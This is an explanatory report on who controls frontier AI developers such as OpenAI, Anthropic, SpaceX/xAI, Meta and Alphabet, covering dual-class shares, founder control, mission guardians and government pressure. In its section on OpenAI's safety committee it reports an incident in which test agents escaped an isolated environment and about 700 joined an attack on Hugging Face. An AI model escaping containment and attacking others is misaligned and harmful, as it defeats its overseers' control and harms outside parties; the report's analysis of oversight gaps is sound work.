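# Frontier AI companies as strategic institutions: who controls them, how governments influence them and what can constrain them

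## What the leading AI companies control and why governments care

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can write software, summarise intelligence reports, search programs for security flaws and answer a schoolchild's questions. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of these models, and their executives decide when a model is ready, who may use it and for what. A company is a strategic institution when these decisions can change a state's security or the distribution of political power.

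Governments were slow to see AI companies as a national security concern. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Fried writes that policymakers had long treated chips and telecommunications networks as national security matters but discussed AI mainly as a social and ethical question. Fried dates the change to the first half of 2026, when the US government quarrelled with the developer Anthropic over military use of its models and then, for some weeks, restricted who could use the newest ones.

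### The companies and their owners

A nonprofit foundation formally controls OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft held about 27% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, according to The Decoder. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing without setting a date for it (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Anthropic, also in San Francisco, makes the Claude models and began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in non-voting stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

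Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a laboratory inside Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. Meta, the publicly traded owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, trains its own models. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds a majority of its votes. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, and Musk has about 80% of its votes (Landymore, 2026, *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*). Microsoft, a software and cloud-computing company with no controlling shareholder, trains its own models and also sells OpenAI's.

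In China, Liang Wenfeng founded and controls DeepSeek, which grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also founded. Alibaba, an online retailer listed in New York and Hong Kong, makes the Qwen models. Z.ai began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University and is listed in Hong Kong. Two privately held companies, ByteDance, which is behind TikTok, and the start-up Moonshot AI, also train large models. In an analysis that Fried quotes, the Center for a New American Security counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

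### What they control

The first thing the leading AI companies control is their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model, and copying them takes almost none of the vast computing needed to train a frontier model. A government therefore has reason to fear that a rival will steal them, and some reason to want a copy of its own. American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and sell answers over the internet, while the leading Chinese developers publish many of theirs for anyone to download. Guarding the weights gives only partial protection, because a competitor can collect large numbers of a model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Fried reports that fear of distillation by Chinese companies helped to persuade Washington to restrict access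 to American models.

Model weights can also get too much attention. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group built its own software around a commercially available model. This suggests that the operator's skill matters a good deal, and that securing the weights would solve only part of a state's problem.

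A model also needs computing power, both for training and for every answer it gives. Alphabet and Microsoft own data centres on a huge scale, but Anthropic rents most of its capacity. According to Lichtenberg, it has agreed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years, whether or not it uses the machines. Together the two contracts come to nearly three times the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Few governments could match such sums for a single project. Relying on these suppliers also leaves Anthropic vulnerable. They sell rival models, handle about 44% of its sales through their cloud marketplaces and, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus, may put their own computing needs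 first. A government could also use them to put pressure on Anthropic.

Expert staff are harder to seize than weights or machines. A state that took over a developer's buildings would still need the people who know how to improve the model, and they could resign. Staff also have some power over their employers. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after employees protested. Many expert staff are foreigners, so restrictions on foreign nationals can affect them too. In June 2026 the US government sought to protect an American advantage by ordering Anthropic to withhold two models from foreign nationals. The order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some who had helped build that advantage.

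Developers also learn what a new model can do before anyone else, often by months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Governments whose own systems contained such flaws had no sure way to know how fast the danger was growing until Anthropic chose to tell them. A June 2026 executive order set up government access to the most capable models before release. RUSI notes that this arrangement is voluntary, but that within days the US government showed it could also give orders.

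The US government has shown that it can make an AI company cut off access to its models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public three days earlier. It could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A French government advisory council called this "the materialization of the kill switch", meaning that an outside power could halt services on which French users depended. European customers had no say in the US order or in Anthropic's response.

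### How a corporation makes decisions

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, the shareholders. Shareholders elect a board of directors, usually with one vote per share. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and the managers below decide nearly everything else, including whom to hire, which models to train and when to release them. Shareholders vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but they cannot instruct an engineer to delay a model. They can replace the directors, who can then appoint a chief executive willing to give that instruction.

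A decision right is the recognised authority to make, block or reverse a particular decision. A chief executive may have the right to release a model and the board may have the right to stop the release, while a government agency has no right over it unless a statute or contract provides one. Power in practice can differ from decision rights. For example, Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic, but Anthropic could not serve its customers for long without their machines.

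Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and those it serves. They must not enrich themselves at the corporation's expense, and they must inform themselves before making decisions. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, seldom overturn a decision that informed directors made honestly. The duty therefore restrains self-dealing much better than bad judgment. In an ordinary corporation it mainly protects shareholders, and someone harmed by a model has no claim under it.

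OpenAI and Anthropic are instead public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form protects directors who give up profit for that purpose but does much less to compel them to do so, since Delaware law lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over how directors balance these interests.

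Control over board elections can also rest with very few people. SpaceX tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk will have enough votes to elect its whole board, so he will choose the people who can dismiss him as chief executive. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors, and the co-founders hold just over half of the votes on most other matters.

### Two risks

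One risk is that a company becomes strong enough to ignore the public. Voters cannot remove its executives, and a government that depends on its models may hesitate to regulate it. Fried sees this risk in any supplier that may suspend service based on its own interpretation of a contract, because its executives then have "a de facto veto over state action". Fried argues that applying terms such as "weapon" or "mass surveillance" requires political and legal judgment, which a democracy assigns to legislatures, courts and military authorities. Fried adds that an army with several suppliers may find in a crisis that an operation complies with one supplier's terms but breaches another's.

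The argument is sound for legislatures and courts, but it is a weaker case for leaving the judgment to a defence ministry, which is a customer with its own interest in a broad reading. The patchwork that Fried considers a hazard is also useful, because an official with an improper request has to find a supplier willing to carry it out.

That official is an example of the other risk, that a government will use a company to escape its own limits. Constitutions restrict searches, legislatures control budgets, and civil servants sometimes refuse orders. Many of these limits do not bind a private company. American agencies, for instance, have bought phone-location records from commercial data brokers when they would have needed a warrant to demand similar records from a phone company. A capable model increases this risk because it can do work that once needed hundreds of officials, any of whom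 might have objected or told a journalist.

A government can also get the same result through pressure, without a purchase, a danger RUSI calls "capture". Each developer negotiates alone with Washington over who sees its models and when. Early access can bring government contracts, and a company that the government has just named a security risk will find it hard to refuse the next request. RUSI proposes a standard for access that all developers share, which would make it easier for each to refuse. How much easier would depend on whether the government had also accepted the standard.

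A law that stops an AI company from coercing a government can also make it easier for the government to abuse the company's model. Suppose that a country's tax office, hospitals and police all rely on one company's model, and the chief executive, angry about a new tax, threatens to end the service. Parliament removes the threat by passing a law that lets a minister order the company to keep serving any public body, for any task the minister certifies as lawful, and keep the order secret. Three years later, another minister uses the law to order the company to run the model over police camera footage and name everyone who attended opposition rallies. The company's usage policy, the contract terms that say what customers may not do with a model, had forbidden this, and its engineers would have refused, but the law now requires the company to comply.

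A legal right for companies to refuse orders would have stopped the second minister, but it would also have given the chief executive more power. Parliament could have done better with a narrower law that covered only services already running and sent each order to a judge. Someone would still have had to decide what counted as the same service.

### Earlier private firms with strategic power

States have faced private power of this kind before. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. From 1765 it collected the taxes of Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men. Parliament took decades to bring it under control. It attached conditions to a rescue loan in 1773, set up a government board to supervise the company in 1784, and transferred its Indian territories to the Crown in 1858. As with AI companies, the state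 came to depend on a company it could not easily direct. But the East India Company governed millions of people in places from which a letter took months to reach London, whereas the US government shut down two AI models overnight. Unlike AI developers, the company also needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years or so, which gave legislators a regular chance to change the terms.

Arms makers such as Krupp in Germany, Vickers in Britain and DuPont in the United States supplied the armies of the world wars, and many people suspected them of wanting the wars. A US Senate committee under Gerald Nye investigated the industry from 1934 to 1936. It documented bribery and price collusion but found little evidence that the manufacturers had drawn the country into the First World War. Governments were the main buyers of heavy weapons, set the specifications and could use the weapons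 without the maker's permission. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell to millions of private customers, and a model that runs on the developer's own servers stays under the developer's control after the sale.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a closer comparison. Ukraine's army relied on it after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Later that year Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so a private citizen decided whether an allied army's operation could go ahead. AI developers can also influence the content of a model's answers, and users may not notice a change, whereas Starlink carries whatever soldiers send over it and they notice at once when coverage stops. AI models are easier to replace, however. Ukraine had no other network of that size to turn to in 2022, while a ministry that loses one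 company's model can switch to a rival's, though this takes time and requires rebuilding some software.

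## Shares, votes and founder control

SpaceX's other investors could not have removed Musk for refusing Ukraine's request, because he held most of the votes even though he owned less than half of the shares. Super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, give founders this control. Lawyers call a company that has them a dual-class company, even if it has more than two classes of shares.

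### The arithmetic

In the most common design, a founder's share carries ten votes and a share sold to the public carries one. If a company has 1,000 shares and the founder owns 91 of them, each with ten votes, the founder casts 910 votes and the holders of the other 909 shares cast 909. The founder can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined while owning 9.1% of the shares.

Suppose each founder share carries *k* votes, every other share carries one, and founder shares make up a fraction *s* of all shares. The founder has a majority of votes when *ks* > 1 − *s*, or equivalently when *s* > 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1% of shares. With twenty, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

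A founder with just enough ten-vote shares to outvote the holders of one-vote shares still has only a 9.1% share of the profits and losses. If the founder insists on a project that loses $1 billion, the other shareholders, who could not stop it, bear $909 million of the loss.

Selling new one-vote shares to the public reduces the founder's percentage of the votes, but a company can avoid this by issuing non-voting shares instead. Super-voting shares usually become one-vote shares when their owner sells them, so sales by other insiders reduce the total number of votes and raise the percentage held by a founder who has not sold.

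### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

At Meta, Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the ten-vote shares. According to the company's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, he holds about 61% of the votes with less than 14% of the shares. He can elect or remove every director without anyone else's support, approve or block a merger, and defeat any proposal from other shareholders. The percentages may have changed since. A later Fortune headline reported that Meta had created a new class of stock after Zuckerberg told directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions.

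Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes. Page and Brin own most of the ten-vote shares and together have about 52% of the votes, according to Alphabet's filings for early 2025. Each has roughly a quarter of the votes, so neither controls the company alone, and if they disagree, the other shareholders can decide the matter. Their ten-vote shares make up only about 6% of all Alphabet's shares, which is below the 9.1% threshold but enough for control because nearly half of the company's shares have no vote. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has few votes, and the board that Page and Brin elect can replace him.

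Musk has more power at SpaceX, and so over xAI, than Zuckerberg has at Meta. Before the listing he held 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put the figure at more than 82% after the listing, a drop consistent with the sale of new one-vote shares. Fortune (2026) estimated that he owned 42% of the equity. He could sell half of that stake to the public and still have a comfortable majority of the votes.

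According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B holders voting alone elect a majority of the directors, and all shareholders together elect the rest. Musk now controls both votes. If he lost his overall majority, he could still choose most of the board as long as he held most of the Class B votes.

The directors cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive either. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains that only a vote of the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common", since boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. A SpaceX director who thought a new Grok model dangerous could argue with Musk or resign, but could not organise a board majority to replace him.

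Shareholders who cannot win a vote can sometimes sue, but SpaceX made this harder too. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other large investors, reviewed the draft prospectus shortly before the listing. In its letter to Musk and the board, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), it objected to a rule that only holders of at least 3% of the shares may sue on the company's behalf. Few investors besides the largest fund managers own that much of a company this large. The bylaws also sent shareholders' disputes to a Texas business court or private arbitration and barred shareholders from suing as a group. The charter allowed Musk to compete with SpaceX through his other businesses.

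### Anthropic's public, non-voting and founder shares

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until they prepared to take the company public. The extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders' pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The October 2026 filing described the new classes of stock, and the final November prospectus kept them.

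| Class | Main holders | Votes on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% | None |

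Employees other than the founders hold another class of shares, with votes on a few matters. A trust holds a single share that lets it elect four of the seven directors.

Investors bought the Class A shares eagerly despite their weak voting rights. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83, above the range of $70 to $78 given a day earlier in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The offering started at 980 million shares, and the banks handling it took up an option on 147 million more. Seven technology companies also bought $26 billion of Class N shares privately. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the total from these sales at nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

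The founder share always carries 50.1% of the voting power of the outstanding shares, and Class A carries the other 49.9%. The founder share's number of votes therefore changes with the number of Class A shares, at about 1.004 votes (0.501/0.499) for each Class A share. With 10 billion Class A shares outstanding, it would have about 10.04 billion votes, and if Anthropic issued another billion, it would have about 11.04 billion. Its votes also increase when Amazon or Google sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, because those shares become Class A shares when sold.

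The formula counts every Class A share, including those whose owners do not vote, so the founders' share of the votes cast is usually above 50.1%. If the owners of 80% of the Class A shares vote, the founders' share is about 55.7%. Anthropic therefore warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot change a result "regardless of how they vote".

With ten-vote shares, a founder who sells or gives away enough stock eventually loses control. Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million Class A shares and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. The arrangement removes a reason to keep stock, but it also lets people control the company with little of their own money at stake. Palantir,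 a data-analysis company, has a similar design, in which its three founders hold shares with an adjustable number of votes.

The seven founders are Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them directs the founder share, so any four can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot form a majority, the founder share's votes must follow the split among Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of Class A votes are in favour. Then 60% of the founder share's votes also go in favour, which keeps overall support at 60%. Class A shareholders, including both the public and the founders themselves, therefore decide the outcome when the founders are deadlocked. Dario Amodei also votes the shares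 of two charities, under agreements that the charities cannot revoke.

Founders can lose membership of the group if they leave Anthropic or sell too many shares, or if the group removes them for cause. The founder share lapses once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days, which could take a very long time. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that founders may confidentially name ranked successors. A Reuters story reprinted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that successors count toward the three-member minimum. People whose names the public does not know could therefore inherit control. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he has no part in directing the share.

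The general vote fills only three of the seven board seats, so Anthropic's founders cannot replace the whole board as Zuckerberg and Musk can. But the listing gave them more control. Previously, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and outside investors holding preferred shares elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founder share now decides all three seats, including the one outside investors controlled. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, partly because they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

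### Suppliers as shareholders and creditors

The buyers in Anthropic's private sale were Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, NVIDIA, AMD, Micron and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Like Amazon, they have no vote on general matters. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Any influence they have comes mainly from their contracts, some of which also make them lenders.

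Broadcom leases computing equipment to Anthropic, lets it borrow the rent and owns some of its stock. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a $42 billion agreement under which Anthropic can cover its quarterly rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period, and unpaid interest is added to the debt every quarter. For $1 billion of rent, Anthropic would owe about $1.09 billion after a year at 9%, or $1.14 billion at 13%. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

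Google's financing is more closely tied to how Anthropic runs its business, because Google can make some of the money depend on revenue targets. Before the listing, Anthropic could still ask Google for $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google's $10 billion share purchase counted towards that sum, leaving $10 billion. AMD had similarly agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and has now paid half.

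These terms could affect a decision about safety. Suppose Anthropic held back a new model for six months because tests showed it was dangerous, and its revenue then fell below one of Google's targets. Google might be entitled to withhold money when Anthropic's sales were weak, and Anthropic's directors would know this when they decided whether to delay the model. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the pressure would be, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published.

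The listing has weakened this pressure for now. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from 30 September 2026, well below the amount it has just raised. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, so it will need very large revenue or more outside money. Zinner cautions that these contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. A supplier also has reasons not to, since doing so would hurt a large customer and reduce the value of its own shares.

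### The case for and against founder control

Founders argue that outside shareholders would make them sacrifice long-term work for the next quarter's profits. DeepMind's history offers some support. Google bought the company in 2014 and paid for years of research with little immediate return, and shareholders could not force Page and Brin to stop. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, likewise argues that extra votes let Alphabet's founders and the investor Warren Buffett fund decade-long projects that eventually succeeded.

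For an AI company, the argument extends to safety. Anthropic says it chose not to develop image and video generators, which could have made money, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic made both decisions before the founder share existed, so they are not evidence that the founders needed one. The founders can reply that Anthropic was then private and that investors in a listed company may be less patient.

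But a founder's votes protect reckless decisions as well as cautious ones. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite investors' complaints, and no one could stop him. Meta also resisted shareholders who tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholders with enough voting power might have forced Meta to change earlier, although many of them had also profited from the products involved. If Musk decided to release an unsafe model, SpaceX's other shareholders could not replace him.

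Founder control makes it harder for the public to hold a company to account, because even a large public pension fund cannot vote the company's leader out. It also reduces the number of people whom a government must win over or intimidate. An official who persuades Musk does not also have to persuade a board with the power to overrule him. But founder control also means that investors who would rather have a government contract cannot remove a founder for refusing an improper request from the government.

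Investors have become more willing to buy shares with weak voting rights. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg reports that Ritter also studied the returns of technology companies that went public from 1980 onwards. In the three years after listing, those with several classes of stock outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

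These returns are evidence against the claim that founder control generally ruins companies, but they do not show that it causes success. Founders of the most sought-after companies can demand extra votes because investors will buy the shares anyway, so some of the advantage probably existed before the listing. Three years of returns are also too few to tell whether founders stay in control too long.

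The Council of Institutional Investors wants unequal votes to end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. Research on older companies gives some support for a limit of about that length. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that dual-class companies tend to be worth more than similar single-class companies when they list, but this advantage disappears within six to nine years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that seven or more years after listing, dual-class companies without a time limit on unequal votes traded at a significant discount to those with one.

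Jackson's comparison covered few companies with time limits, and founders who accept a limit may differ in other ways from those who refuse one. There are also big exceptions to the averages. Google, which listed in 2004, and Meta, which listed in 2012, are still under founder control and among the world's most valuable companies. More importantly, all these studies measure what happened to shareholders, and a model that helps criminals attack hospitals could harm millions of people without lowering its maker's share price.

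Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has adopted a time limit on its founders' extra votes. If they had adopted a seven-year limit when they listed, Musk and Anthropic's founders would still have kept those votes until 2033. After that, most of the power would have passed to fund managers, who have a duty to their clients but no particular duty to people an AI model might harm.

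## Foundations and trusts that appoint the board

OpenAI and Anthropic let someone other than shareholders choose directors in an attempt to protect people their models might harm. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints OpenAI's whole board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees, elects most of Anthropic's. Each is a mission guardian, meaning a foundation, trust or group of directors that can overrule investors for the sake of a company's stated mission.

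A guardian that can only appoint directors has to act indirectly. Suppose a chief executive plans to release a model next week and the guardian thinks it dangerous. The guardian must first learn of the plan. It can then ask the directors to stop the release and, if they refuse, replace them. The new directors must then meet and either order the chief executive to wait or replace the chief executive. A guardian with a veto can forbid the release directly. Under either arrangement, the guardian may never object if its members owe their places to the chief executive, and if investors can dismiss it, they may do so after its first objection.

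### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Microsoft was the subsidiary's largest investor, but neither it nor the other investors had a vote on the charity's board. The directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to the charity's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity.

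On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need investors' consent and gave Microsoft almost no warning. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. Many of them were expecting to sell shares in a deal that the crisis had put at risk. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

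The directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff, and they had given the staff little explanation. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The episode therefore shows little about whether a guardian can stop a dangerous model, but it does show that a guardian with every formal power can fail to remove a chief executive whom employees and investors want to keep.

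### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the charity would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware resisted, and OpenAI instead turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the charity still controls. It completed the change in October 2025.

The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft. Employees and other investors had about 47%. The restructuring also removed a cap on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, calls it a major loss for the public but acknowledges that the Foundation gained a stake now worth close to $200 billion.

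The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, so its control does not depend on the size of this stake. These shares are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the powers that the Foundation's shares carry. The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

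On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose delaying a model for three months would cost $5 billion in sales and slightly reduce the risk of a serious accident. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the two and choose the sales. OpenAI's directors may not count the lost sales as a loss to shareholders. They might still argue that the mission needs the money because a poorer company could do less safety research, so they have more discretion than the rule appears to allow.

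The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can overrule that decision. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the information its directors regularly receive.

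At the time of the restructuring, all the other Foundation directors also sat on the company's board. Their Foundation role required them to judge whether the company's directors, themselves included, were putting safety first. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

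OpenAI promised the attorneys general that directors who serve on both boards would have annual training in their separate duties, and that it would have a second Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, to the Foundation's board. Christiano joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

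Kolter and Christiano are a minority on the Foundation's board. The other directors could vote to narrow the committee's powers, although the Foundation would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

State attorneys general normally have no say in how a company chooses its directors, but they did at OpenAI because a charity controlled it. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and because it has no shareholders who could sue if its directors fail to do so, the state's attorney general acts for the public. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as the representative of the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware had jurisdiction because OpenAI incorporated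 there, and California because the charity held assets there.

Either attorney general could have gone to court to argue that the charity was giving up control of the business or accepting too little for it. Investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on the restructuring, so OpenAI had good reason to avoid a long lawsuit. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired a financial adviser to examine the deal. A year later, both states agreed not to object in return for the terms on control and safety.

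California's agreement binds OpenAI until both sides consent in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. If OpenAI had failed to appoint a second Foundation-only director, or had withheld board papers from Kolter, the state could easily have proved it. The state would struggle to prove that directors were privately thinking about profit when they approved a model, and a judge would also hesitate to decide whether the model was safe.

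The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general cannot veto these changes but can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and use the notice period to prepare a lawsuit.

The clause about headquarters has no obvious connection with safety. California used its power over a charity partly to keep jobs and tax revenue. That is fairly harmless, but an attorney general, who is elected in both states, could also threaten to object to OpenAI's next restructuring to get a political favour. OpenAI could challenge a baseless objection in court, but it might prefer to do the favour if it needed to raise money quickly.

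Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, sued to hold it to its original purpose. He argued that Altman and others had betrayed the charity. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI. A federal jury found against him on 18 May 2026, as Gioino reports. The verdict left the restructuring in place but did not settle whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to the two states, which remains for the attorneys general to pursue.

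### The Safety and Security Committee's record

The trial also produced the best public evidence that OpenAI's guardian has changed a decision about a model. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or how long it held them back, so the delays could have been anything from a few days' wait for a test result to six months' wait for a model to become safe.

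Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026 and gave the committee credit for these delays, but found "early warning signs" that the Foundation was not exercising enough oversight. Its main example was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had reported it.

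No public evidence shows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee had authority to act, because its remit covers the development of models as well as their release. But its power to halt a release could not stop agents that were already causing harm during testing. To stop them, the committee would have needed to know in June what OpenAI's engineers knew.

The review also found no evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the committee, whose members work part-time, although it had hired staff to give away money. The Foundation had no chief executive. Two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards while running companies that were significant customers of OpenAI.

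OpenAI had also not explained publicly which decisions count as matters of "safety and security". The group asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If OpenAI's managers considered the contract purely commercial, the directors could take profit into account and the committee might never see it. For its veto to be effective, the committee needs some say in which decisions count as safety and security matters.

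The group had opposed the restructuring and so had a reason to look for faults, but its account of the incident relies largely on OpenAI's own disclosures. It had also criticised OpenAI for not naming a second Foundation-only director, but OpenAI soon appointed Christiano to that role, before the deadline.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders chose to set up a trust to oversee the company, which was never a charity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, argues that the directors of a public benefit corporation still have no incentive to consider the public, since only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The company therefore gave the trust a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. It is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees must serve a stated aim, in this case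 the same as Anthropic's own, instead of named beneficiaries.

The number of directors that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect rose in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

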